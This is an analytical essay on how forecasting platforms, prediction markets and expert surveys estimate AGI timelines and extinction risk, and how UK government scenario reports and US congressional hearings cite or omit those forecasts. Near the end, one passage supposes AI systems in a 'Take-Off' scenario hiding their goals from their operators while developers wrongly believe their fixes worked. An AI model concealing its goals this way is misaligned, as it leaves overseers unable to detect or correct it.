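# Crowd forecasts about AI in government reports, legislative testimony and official risk assessments

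## Forecasting platforms, prediction markets and expert surveys on AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Governments that want to plan for it need some idea of when it might arrive and how much harm it could do, but no statistical office collects data on either. Officials instead have estimates from forecasting platforms, prediction markets and expert surveys. A forecasting platform is a website that combines people's forecasts and later scores them. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a rough probability. An expert survey asks a chosen group of specialists for their estimates, usually once and without scoring them afterwards. Platforms and markets produce crowd forecasts, each of which is a single probability or date that combines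 many people's forecasts.

Estimates often appear in briefing papers as just a year or a percentage. Two such figures can look comparable even though they come from different people, were calculated differently and refer to different events.

### How Metaculus arrives at a date

The best-known platform for questions about AI is Metaculus, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of technologies such as AI. Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and forecast. Users stake no money, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains, but compete for places on yearly leaderboards, medals and, in tournaments, cash prizes. They are therefore volunteers who enjoy forecasting. Some know a great deal about AI, but the platform doesn't require expertise.

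According to its *FAQ*, Metaculus combines forecasts by keeping only the latest one from each person, giving newer forecasts more weight than older ones, and leaving out bots by default. The site normally displays the result, called the community prediction, as a median, the point with half of the weight on either side. Because of the weighting, only about the square root of the number of forecasters need to enter or update a forecast before the figure moves substantially. On a question with 1,800 forecasters, that is a little over forty people.

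For a Metaculus question about a date, each forecaster submits a probability distribution over the possible dates. Metaculus combines these into one distribution and reports the dates by which the cumulative probability reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. The 50% date is the median, and the other two bound the middle half of the distribution.

In a simplified, hypothetical example, nine people each name the year in which they expect some AI milestone, and their answers count equally. When the years are sorted from earliest to latest, the fifth is the median, and the middle 50% runs from the third to the seventh.

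| Group | Nine invented forecasts, in order | Median | Middle 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2036, 2045, 2060, 2090 | 2032 | 2029–2045 | 2042 |
| B | 2030, 2031, 2031, 2032, 2032, 2032, 2033, 2033, 2034 | 2032 | 2031–2033 | 2032 |
| C | 2027, 2027, 2028, 2028, 2032, 2070, 2080, 2090, 2100 | 2032 | 2028–2080 | 2054 |

A paper that quoted only the median would report 2032 for all three groups. Group B nearly agrees on that year, but only one person in group C forecasts it, and the others expect the milestone either within a few years or late in the century. A minister should probably prepare quite differently for group B's forecasts than for group C's. The median is useful because one extreme answer has little effect on it. If the last person in group A changed 2090 to 2190, the median would stay at 2032, while the average would rise by eleven years.

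At one point, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) showed a forecast of July 2032, with a range from 28 November 2027 to December 2041 and 1.4% of the probability after 2199. Quoting only "2032" leaves out a one-in-four chance of arrival before the end of November 2027 and an equal chance that it would take until 2042 or longer.

Metaculus scores forecasters when a question resolves. Its scores are based on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which rewards honest forecasts. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a die. Forecasting the true 17% chance of rolling a six earns an average of −0.45 per roll, while forecasts of 5% and 30% earn lower averages of −0.54 and −0.51. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

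However, Metaculus gives forecasters little reward for accuracy on questions about AGI. It averages each score over the whole period a question was scheduled to stay open, and counts any time left after an early settlement as zero. The question on general AI opened in August 2020 and is scheduled to close in December 2199. If such a system appeared in July 2032, about twelve years of scores would be averaged over 179 years, and a forecaster who had been right all along would keep roughly a fifteenth of the score. The rule prevents people from gaming questions that can only settle early in one direction, but it leaves reputation and curiosity as the main incentives to forecast AGI well.

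### What counts as "general" AI on Metaculus

Metaculus has one question about when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive and another about the first "general" one. In a 2026 copy of its question list, Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for the weakly general question (middle 50%: 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029) and 8 November 2030 for the general question (middle 50%: 26 March 2028 to October 2036). Both medians have changed a good deal over the years.

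The weakly general and general AI questions differ in their resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when and how a question settles. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* preserves the weakly general question's criteria from when it had a different title. The fullest text for the general question is in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy on Manifold, where users bet play money. Each question lists four requirements, and one system must meet all four.

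| | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files |
| Language and knowledge | At least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | At least 90% average accuracy on a large question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
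| Problem solving | Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data | At least 90% on the interview-level programming problems of the APPS benchmark, with one attempt at each |
| Acting in an environment | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions |
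| Human yardstick | A typical college-educated person could easily do all of it | At least some people could do all of it |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a contest of this kind for chatbots. Winograd schemas are sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The SAT is an American university entrance exam. *Montezuma's Revenge* is a video game that was long difficult for learning programs because the player must do many things right before scoring any points.

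Each item in the general question is harder. Its Turing test lasts two hours, and judges are instructed to ask difficult questions meant to expose the machine. The knowledge and programming items replace school-level tests with a wide range of specialist subjects and job-interview problems. The largest step is probably the last, which replaces a video game with a physical robot that has to assemble parts, since progress in software doesn't automatically carry over to physical manipulation. A single system has to satisfy every item, so the settlement date depends on whichever is met last. Even if a system passed the conversation, knowledge and programming tests, the question would stay open until someone connected it to a competent robot.

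Both questions also require the system to be "unified", a condition meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs under one label. The system must be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report aloud on its progress in the game. Either question can settle on a public demonstration or on a confident, credible statement by the developers. If people dispute a claim, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote.

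The resolution criteria have also changed. The Manifold copy requires at least 75% accuracy in every subject of the question-and-answer dataset, as well as a 90% average. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised, Tested*, an online reference site's copy of the Metaculus page from 26 February 2026, omits the 75% minimum. Under the stricter text, one subject below 75% would have prevented the criteria from being met. The title of the weakly general question once included the words "Artificial General Intelligence", so an old citation of "the Metaculus AGI date" may refer to the easier of the two tests.

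Neither set of criteria is a good measure of economic effects. Every item is a short task that takes hours at most, except perhaps the model car, and a system could complete them all and still be unable to run a project for several weeks. It is also hard to know how many forecasters are predicting when the criteria will be met and how many are responding only to the question's title. Scoring is supposed to penalize forecasters who go by the title, but it doesn't penalize them much on a question open until 2199.

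### The question in the AI Impacts surveys

The first thing to check in an expert survey is who was chosen and who replied. An early and much-quoted survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom drew 170 responses. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the hundred most-cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, a field whose members already thought the goal was worth pursuing. The conference attendees were also the most likely to reply.

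The research group AI Impacts has since run a larger series. Its first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), invited machine learning researchers by email and offered to pay them for completing the questionnaire, regardless of how accurate their forecasts were. Nobody tracks the respondents' accuracy over time the way Metaculus tracks its users'.

These surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI. The 2023 edition, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were told to ignore tasks that inherently call for a human, such as sitting on a jury, to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution, a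 smooth curve that can extend far into the future, to the 1,714 answers. Survey results are usually given as a probability by a certain year, and the combined curve put a 10% chance on HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2022 survey had given 2029 and 2060.

An official who finds 2027 (Metaculus, weakly general), 2030 (Metaculus, general) and 2047 (AI Impacts) can't conclude from these dates alone that amateurs expect powerful AI much sooner than specialists do. HLMI covers every task, including all physical work, and has a cost condition that the Metaculus questions lack. A machine that qualified as HLMI could almost certainly build the model Ferrari and pass the programming test, but a machine that passed all four Metaculus items might still do plumbing worse than a human plumber, or at a higher cost. Anyone who answered both questions consistently would therefore put HLMI at the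 same date as the general question or later. The survey also asked researchers to assume no wars or other disruptions to science. The Metaculus criteria don't mention this assumption, which should make the survey's date earlier. The researchers answered in 2023, with roughly three years less evidence than the forecasters behind the 2026 medians.

Some of the seventeen-year gap between 2030 and 2047 surely reflects a real difference of opinion, but the two dates alone are not enough to determine how much.

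One survey can't simply stand in for another. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a questionnaire from late 2019 that defined its target as machines able to do "every or almost every" task that people can currently do, with no condition on cost. Its 50% date was 2060, the same year that AI Impacts obtained in 2022 for its own, stricter definition, so a table listing both would seem to show agreement despite the different definitions. The 2019 work also followed a small panel whose 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the shift was not statistically significant.

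### Market prices and the cost of waiting

In a prediction market the respondents are traders, whose influence grows with their stake. They need no separate scoring, since they gain or lose by the result. Market enthusiasts' main objection to forecasting platforms is that platforms do not weight forecasts by stake. The essay *Metaculus and medians* relays a complaint from its author's friend, who was sure that a popular claim about the digital currency Tether was wrong but could not bet heavily against it on Metaculus, where someone else's casual guess would count as much as an informed view. The defence of equal weighting is that it also stops cranks from gaining influence by staking more.

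The yes-or-no play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* once stood at 29%. Its text referred to the weakly general question on Metaculus, and one trader had bet on "no" because of that question's *Montezuma's Revenge* and "unified system" conditions. But the market was to settle according to whether industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived, so the 29% was a price for that looser event. Another user refused to bet on those terms, saying the experts would be biased. Markets on dates can also differ from platforms in the statistic they show. Manifold displayed its copy of the general question as an "expected" year, 2036.38, which is an average, and as group A showed, an average can fall a decade after the median of the same forecasts.

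Market prices for events far in the future can be distorted by the return traders could earn elsewhere, whatever they believe about AI. For example, a contract might pay one dollar in ten years if AGI has arrived by then. If a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the market pays no interest on stakes, a certain dollar in ten years is worth about 68 cents today. A trader who puts the chance of AGI at 30% should therefore pay no more than 20 cents for "yes" (30% of 68) and 47 cents for "no" (70% of 68). Because a "yes" and a "no" together always cost a dollar, "no" falls to 47 cents only when "yes" rises to about 53 cents. This trader does best not to trade while "yes" costs between 20 and 53 cents.

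A sceptic who puts the chance of AGI at 2% values "no" at 66 cents, so betting against AGI pays only if "yes" costs more than 34 cents. If a few enthusiasts bid 25 cents, neither the sceptic nor the trader who believes in 30% has reason to trade. A price of 25% is therefore compatible with most informed people putting the chance at 2% or with most putting it at 30%. The gap narrows if the market pays interest on stakes or the horizon is short. With one year to run, the sceptic would step in once "yes" rose above about 6 cents. This is why a price for next month's election is more trustworthy than a price for 2036, quite apart from how hard each event is to foresee.

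### Why extinction forecasts resist scoring

The Metaculus list of 2026 includes a question about the end of humanity and another about the highest score on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of visual puzzles, before 2027. For the ARC-AGI-2 question, Metaculus showed a median of 96.5 with a range from 94.4 to 98.3, from 755 forecasters. Metaculus can grade all 755 against the actual top score early in 2027.

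The other question is whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. The community prediction was 1%, from 168 forecasters.

If AGI arrived in November 2030, in line with the median for the general question, the question could not be resolved before late 2035. A bigger problem than the delay is that Metaculus can score the forecasts only if humanity survives, which removes the incentive for honesty that the scoring rule normally provides. If humanity survives, a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% and enters that figure gets −0.105 on the logarithmic scale, while entering 0.1%, the lowest forecast Metaculus accepts, gets −0.001. Forecasters therefore get the best score by entering 0.1% whatever they believe. Many presumably answer sincerely anyway, out of a sense of what the exercise is for.

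Humanity's survival would also be very weak evidence about who had been right. A forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance would score −0.01 and one who gave it a 5% chance would score −0.05, a tiny difference for a fivefold disagreement that matters greatly to a government. On ordinary questions, a site can collect hundreds of events that it rated at 5% and check whether about one in twenty happened. No comparable set of extinction questions exists, and a good record on benchmarks and elections is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

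The displayed 1% has the same weakness as any median reported alone. Leaving aside the weighting by date, if 100 of the 168 forecasters had entered 1% and the other 68 had entered 20%, the page would still show 1%, although the average would be close to 9%.

Prediction markets cannot fill the gap either. A contract that pays out upon human extinction is worthless to a buyer, who loses the bet if humanity survives and cannot collect if it does not. Its price should be near zero however great the danger, so a low price is not evidence that the risk is low. Expert surveys avoid the distorted incentive because they do not score respondents. Someone who believes the risk is 10% can say so, but nobody will ever be able to check the estimate.

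## The UK Government Office for Science papers, 2023 to 2026

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the UK government's chief scientific adviser, wrote *Future risks of frontier AI* for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023. "Frontier AI" is the government's name for the most capable general-purpose models. The paper came out in October 2023 as an annex to a longer discussion paper, with a notice that it does not state government policy. GO-Science drew on published research and consulted more than fifty experts between April and September 2023. The paper's references include a Metaculus question.

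### Paragraph 33 and its footnotes

Most of what GO-Science reported about when AGI might arrive is in paragraph 33, which opens with a warning that AGI "is not inevitable" and then gives estimates from four kinds of source.

| Source | Estimate in paragraph 33 | Reference behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys, 2011–2022 | 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040–2068 | None in that sentence; an earlier paragraph lists the surveys |
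| Surveys of the public | "Much sooner", no year | One 2023 poll by the research company Public First |
| "Prediction platforms" | "Much sooner", no year | One Metaculus question |
| Experts GO-Science consulted | 2025 to 2070 to never | GO-Science's own conversations |

In the range for expert surveys, 2040 and 2068 are each the 50% date of a whole survey, and individual researchers' answers spread much further in both directions. GO-Science did not say which survey produced which year. Five of the surveys it listed earlier in the paper date from 2011 to 2022, including Müller and Bostrom's and two rounds by AI Impacts, and they did not all ask about the same thing.

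Paragraph 33 quotes only 50% dates, which also leaves out the chance of early arrival, the part that matters most in a paper about risk. The 50% date in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, 2060, falls inside GO-Science's range, but the survey also gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2029, about six years after the summit.

GO-Science used "prediction platforms" to mean forecasting platforms, but its only source is one Metaculus question about the first "weakly general" AI system, which footnote 48 cites as accessed in October 2023. The text doesn't give the median, the spread around it or the number of forecasters, so a reader cannot tell whether "much sooner" means 2026 or 2036. The footnote doesn't settle this because it links to a live page, where the forecast can change. Someone who looked it up in 2026 could have found a median of September 2027, which may differ from the one GO-Science saw.

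The choice of question is a more serious problem. GO-Science defined AGI in its glossary as human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks. A system could meet the criteria of the weakly general question while failing at most office work. Paragraph 33 therefore puts surveys about human-level AI next to a forecast of an easier milestone, and part of the gap between them comes from the different definitions.

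Metaculus was also running a harder question, on the first "general" system. On 31 October 2022, a year before GO-Science's paper, the median was 2028 for the weakly general question and 2040 for the general one. Since 2040 was also the early end of GO-Science's survey range, the harder question would not have supported the claim at that time that the platform expected AGI "much sooner" than all the surveys. The claim may have been true of both questions by October 2023, but the footnote supports it only for the easier one.

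The last estimate comes from the consulted experts, whose range runs from 2025 to 2070 to never. GO-Science said in a note to the paragraph that it had not run a large survey and did not claim a representative sample. One enthusiast can set the early end of such a range and one sceptic the late end, and consulting more people can widen it but not narrow it. GO-Science added that several people at frontier laboratories thought some form of AGI possible within five to ten years (2028 to 2033), while other experts thought it impossible. It did not count how many held each view.

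### The warnings around the estimates

GO-Science attached caveats to these figures, some of which apply only partly to crowd forecasts. In paragraph 20 it called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress. It said forecasts have to make assumptions, may draw on too narrow a pool of expertise, and may miss factors such as regulation, public acceptance or what people could achieve by combining several AI systems. It considered forecasts stronger when analysts combine them with qualitative insight.

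None of the AI forecasts that GO-Science cited in that paragraph is a crowd forecast. Two are individual authors' analyses, one extrapolating the performance of language models and the other modelling how growth in computing power affects the speed of progress. A third, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, argues that "transformative" AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely. The complaint about missing factors applies better to a formula than to Metaculus, where forecasters can allow for a new law or a public backlash if they think it matters. The complaint about narrow expertise does apply to Metaculus, because its forecasters are self-selected volunteers. Readers who follow GO-Science's footnotes will find the estimate below 1% and a platform whose forecasters expected a weaker system far earlier, but neither forecast appears in the main text.

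Paragraph 21 covers surveys of experts, business leaders and the public since the early 1970s. GO-Science warned that differences in questions and definitions make direct comparison difficult, and that small samples, poor design and selection bias can distort the results. These are good reasons not to merge several expert surveys into one range, but paragraph 33 does so. The list of surveys also includes the same 2019 study twice.

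GO-Science warned in paragraph 31 that many of the experts who say AGI is imminent have a commercial interest in it, and that independent experts generally cannot inspect the systems. It explained in paragraph 32 that a reputation for powerful models helps companies attract investment and users. The same caution applies to GO-Science's own consultation, since seven of the fifty people it thanked by name worked at Google DeepMind. The acknowledgements do not show which of the fifty gave a date.

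GO-Science did not compare the companies' timelines with Metaculus forecasts, though doing so could have been useful. Most Metaculus forecasters have no product to sell, so their early dates cannot be dismissed as marketing. But they read the companies' announcements and may be impressed by them, so they are not independent of the companies. An early crowd forecast is therefore some evidence that the companies' timelines are more than marketing, but it is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of forecasters.

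In paragraph 36 GO-Science questioned whether AGI is a useful concept. It argued that a model's risks depend more on its capabilities and how people use it than on the range of tasks at which it matches humans. A future model might far surpass people at some tasks, lag behind at others, and be dangerous without anyone calling it AGI. If that is right, a forecast date for AGI, whether from a survey or a crowd, is a poor guide to when governments should act.

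However, this argument counts against only one kind of question. In paragraph 37, GO-Science recommended finding metrics for abilities such as planning and autonomy so that officials could watch for worrying developments. Metaculus hosts questions about measurable results on particular tests, and forecasts of those results would have suited GO-Science's approach better than the forecast it cited.

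### The probability yardstick

The annex reproduces the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment's probability yardstick, which British intelligence analysts use to give phrases such as "highly unlikely" a fixed meaning. The examples in the right-hand column come from the UK government paper itself.

| Phrase | Probability | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | None |
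| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Many experts' view of an existential threat from AI |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | An early end to the debate about existential risk |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | None |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | A few more companies entering the frontier market within 18 months |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Commercial incentives influencing what industry figures say |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Frontier models becoming more capable over the next few years |

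The gaps between the bands keep neighbouring phrases distinct, but leave some probabilities, such as 7%, without a phrase. A reader can look up "highly likely" in paragraph 32 and know roughly how confident GO-Science was. But GO-Science doesn't explain which of the paper's phrases follow the scale, and none of the AGI estimates use it. The laboratory staff thought AGI was "a possibility", which could mean 3% or 45%.

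The problem is clearest for existential risk, which GO-Science defined as human extinction or the collapse of society. The summary reports that many experts see such a threat as "highly unlikely", or 10–20% on the yardstick. Paragraph 87 describes the same view as a risk of "very low likelihood", a phrase that is not on the scale and sounds more like a remote chance of 5% or less. A 15% chance of collapse would justify a very different budget from a 1% chance. GO-Science was describing other people's opinions and probably did not intend the wording to be this exact, but readers can be expected to use a numerical scale when a paper includes one.

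GO-Science gave the experts more weight than the crowd. It gave a range of years for the expert surveys, a range and two further sentences for the experts it consulted, and part of one sentence, with no number, for the forecasting platforms. Leaving the number out was understandable, because printing the median of the weakly general question as a date for AGI would have misled more people than the vague phrase did. GO-Science could have avoided both problems by naming the question and giving its median, its middle 50% and the number of forecasters in a single sentence.

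GO-Science did include the early view in the paper, in one of its five foresight scenarios. Each scenario describes a possible future that officials can use to test policy, whether or not it is likely. In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a company says as 2030 approaches that it has built an AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. Someone who gave such an event a 5% chance could still use the scenario to plan for it.

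### The main discussion paper

The annex accompanied the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), which the government released the week before the summit (Landi, 2023, *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?*). Its eight-member expert review panel included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

The link post *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" Discussion Paper* reproduces a passage on loss of control that covers the same disagreement as paragraph 33. Some experts believe highly capable general-purpose agents might appear soon, and others doubt anyone will ever build them. The passage describes loss of control as a hypothetical and "hotly disputed" risk. It gives no year or probability from either side and no crowd forecast. "Soon" is even less informative than "much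 sooner" in the annex, which readers could at least compare with the survey years.

### The scenarios of 2024

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) developed the five scenarios in more detail, drawing on the same evidence base as the 2023 annex. The report is dated January 2024, but GO-Science published it in April 2025. The executive summary contains no crowd forecast and gives no probability for any scenario. It describes scenarios as a tool for exploring uncertainty and says they are "not predictions."

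The method helps explain why GO-Science gave no probabilities for its scenarios. It chose five factors that were both important and uncertain: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each factor it defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. GO-Science tested the outcomes against one another and dropped combinations that looked implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

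The experts voted for variety, so the five scenarios are not the five most likely futures, and readers cannot assume that each has a 20% chance. The method still involves judgements about likelihood, because rejecting 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent amounts to giving them probabilities close to zero. GO-Science did not state these judgements as numbers, so later readers cannot check how good they were.

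GO-Science also used the research company Thinks to ask members of the public about the scenarios, including how plausible each one seemed. It acknowledged that the exercise was smaller and faster than ideal. As far as the summary shows, participants made no forecasts that could later be scored.

### The 2026 edition

Three years of progress in AI made the first set of scenarios out of date, and GO-Science replaced them in June 2026 with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It prepared the report with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The reference list has more than a hundred entries but does not include Metaculus or any prediction market or forecasting panel. GO-Science put the likelihood of each scenario outside the report's scope.

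GO-Science gave "deep uncertainty" as its reason for using scenarios, meaning that people know neither what will happen nor everything that could. It distinguished this from risk and argued that more data or calculated probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. Scenarios let officials see how a policy would perform under different conditions without first agreeing on which to expect.

In the 2026 set, progress in AI capability slows in two scenarios, continues on current trends in two, and accelerates sharply in one. GO-Science scored each factor from 1 to 5, and the table compares each scenario's capability score with that of the closest scenario in the earlier set.

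| 2026 scenario | Closest 2024 scenario | Capability, 2024 | Capability, 2026 | AI's level in the 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 3 | 1 | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks |
| Augmented Growth | None | – | 3 | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks |
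| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The lower scores do not reflect lower expectations, because GO-Science scored capability relative to the present. A score of 1 in the 2026 edition still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

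As in 2023, GO-Science advised policymakers not to "over-fixate" on AGI, because the term has no agreed definition and AI could transform society well before anyone reaches the threshold. The report's glossary again defines AGI as human-level performance or better across *most* cognitive tasks. By that definition, three of the five scenarios include AGI by 2030, and so does the path on which current trends continue. An annex quotes a stricter definition from Morris and colleagues, a system that can do *any* cognitive task a human can, and only the Take-Off scenario comes close to meeting it. The AGI date on the trend-continues path is near the 2026 Metaculus median for the general question, November 2030, but GO-Science never mentions that figure and gives no probability for its own path.

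### The trends it used instead

The 2026 edition relies on expert judgement and on measured trends, many of them from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and the research institute Epoch AI. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that a model completes about half the time. GO-Science reported that this time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It warned that the measure covers particular tasks at partial reliability and does not show that AI could work alone for as long in other kinds of job.

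The dates look wrong. An increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours is a factor of 180, or about seven and a half doublings, so over 23 months the length would have doubled about every three months. Elsewhere in the report, GO-Science gives a doubling time of about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the report's starting date is probably a year late. Correcting it gives a doubling time of just under five months.

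On GO-Science's trend-continues path, AI can by 2030 complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. A working month is about 165 hours, fewer than four doublings from 12 hours. At one doubling every seven months, models would reach it in software around the spring of 2028, and at one every five months, around the autumn of 2027. GO-Science's "continuation" puts this up to two or three years later than the trend line does. A delay could be reasonable, since most work is messier than the test tasks and growth in computing power may slow. GO-Science also wrote that its higher scenarios do not simply extrapolate from any one benchmark. But the length of the delay is itself a forecast, and the report doesn't give it.

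The Epoch AI figures concern the inputs to AI. According to the report, the performance of the leading clusters of AI chips has doubled every 10 months since 2020, and training datasets for frontier language models have grown 2.7 times a year, so developers may run out of public human-written text before 2030. GO-Science also relayed an estimate that by 2028 the clusters will be up to about 20 times as powerful as today's, "in line with" the 10-month trend. At that rate, however, they would be only eight times as powerful at the end of 2028 as in June 2026. Projecting a measured trend forward takes assumptions, so governments should check these figures as carefully as crowd forecasts.

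### Whether to put numbers on scenarios

GO-Science had good reasons to leave out probabilities. The strongest may be that the scenarios assume no new intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test policies against them, though GO-Science did not give this as a reason. In the 2024 edition, GO-Science called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The scenarios are therefore unlikely by design to unfold exactly as described, and any useful probability would have to be conditional on the government not intervening.

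Another obstacle is that each 2026 scenario specifies outcomes for six factors. If each outcome had an even chance and the factors were independent, the chance of all six occurring together would be 1 in 64, or less than 2%. A minister who saw 2% beside every scenario might conclude that none deserved attention, although something resembling one of them will probably happen. GO-Science also expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another, so the percentages would not need to add up to 100.

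Another risk of attaching probabilities to scenarios is that departments might plan only for the most likely one. If officials gave one scenario 60%, a 5% scenario with terrible consequences might get no attention. A crowd median could have the same effect, particularly if the forecasters had been asked a different question from the one on the report's cover, as in the 2023 footnote.

The argument against GO-Science's choice is that departments have limited money, so they have to judge how likely a scenario is before paying for a safeguard against it. Suppose a safeguard costs £50 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage in Take-Off but none in the other scenarios. It is worth buying if Take-Off has more than a 5% chance, so an official who approves or rejects it is implicitly judging whether the chance is that high. Scenarios can help identify policies that work in every future, but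 they can't settle how much to spend on a policy that helps in only one.

When a report gives no probabilities for its scenarios, its users make their own judgements about which are likely. The 2026 edition includes a case study from the Department of Health and Social Care, which used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The department treated high capability as a baseline assumption because it saw the strategic question as how the health system would deploy advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. That assumption is a confident forecast. The department could fairly argue that stress tests should concentrate on demanding futures, but the two scenarios it dropped are also difficult. In Open Frontier, for example, criminals and hostile states make wide use of freely available models. If AI progress did stall, a health service that had planned only for advanced AI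 could have spent heavily on the wrong things.

GO-Science's own text also uses the language of probability. It wrote that systems near human level "are likely to emerge" in some strategic domains within the next few years, and that the frontier market "is expected to remain" concentrated. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reported the second claim as something "the government expects". Under the guidance, departments consider whether a shock would make certain scenarios "more or less likely" and prepare for "low probability, high impact events". Both tasks require some initial idea of the probabilities. The 2026 edition does not include the yardstick either, so readers have less guidance on what "likely" means than they had in 2023.

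It is also odd for a government that maintains a probability yardstick to treat deep uncertainty as a reason to avoid probabilities. Intelligence analysts rarely know the full range of what a foreign government might do, but they still use the yardstick, and its wide bands reflect how rough their judgements are.

Forecasts without probabilities are hard to evaluate. In "AI Disappoints", the slowest of the 2023 scenarios, AI systems in 2030 still struggle with multi-step tasks and usually need close human oversight. By June 2026, GO-Science was writing that AI systems "already operate with high autonomy" and surpass experts in certain domains, so the scenario was out of date more than three years before 2030. GO-Science had never said how likely the scenario was, so it cannot be called a failed forecast. If GO-Science had given slow progress a 30% chance, it could now learn from comparing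 that estimate with what happened. The replacement, Slow Burn, assumes much more capable AI. GO-Science explained the change by writing that AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint".

The case for leaving out probabilities is weaker when they are attached to measurable events instead of whole scenarios. GO-Science already asks departments how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would need to measure. A forecasting platform could ask, for example, whether METR will report, by the end of 2027, a model that completes month-long software tasks half the time. That question has a measurable answer and can resolve well before 2030. British policy has little influence on the outcome, so the assumption of no intervention hardly matters. A department that saw the probability rise from 20% to 60% would have a reason to review its plans for the Take-Off scenario, without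 anyone claiming that the whole scenario was 60% likely.

This would work much less well for the security part of that scenario, in which AI systems hide their goals from the people who run them. A forecasting question can be resolved only if someone observes the answer, and in Take-Off the developers wrongly believe that their fixes have worked.

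## Witnesses before the United States Congress

Since 2023, witnesses have given Congress many dates for the arrival of powerful AI, relying mostly on company leaders, trends in test results or their own judgement. Several prominent statements on the subject contain no crowd forecast, including those by a former member of OpenAI's board, the head of an institute that studies AI risk and an economist who works on automation. Other witnesses may have quoted Metaculus or a prediction market, but Congress hears from many people about AI and outsiders cannot easily find everything they submit.

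### Hearings, closed forums and written answers

At a committee hearing, a witness submits a written statement, speaks for about five minutes and then answers members' questions. At a House hearing on the future of AI on 17 September 2025, the chair, Representative Nancy Mace, told the witnesses that members had read their statements and that the record would include them in full (House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). She also swore them in, as a committee rule requires. Senator Richard Blumenthal swore in his witnesses at a July 2023 hearing, following committee custom (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

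Under federal law, a witness commits perjury by wilfully stating something material under oath that they do not believe. This is a weak check on forecasts, because a witness who sincerely expects AGI by 2029 can say so without committing perjury, however poor their reasons. If a witness quoted a Metaculus median, the oath would cover whether the site displayed that figure, but not whether the Metaculus question was relevant to the witness's point. Only the members' questions can test that, and in Mace's hearing each member had five minutes to question all three witnesses.

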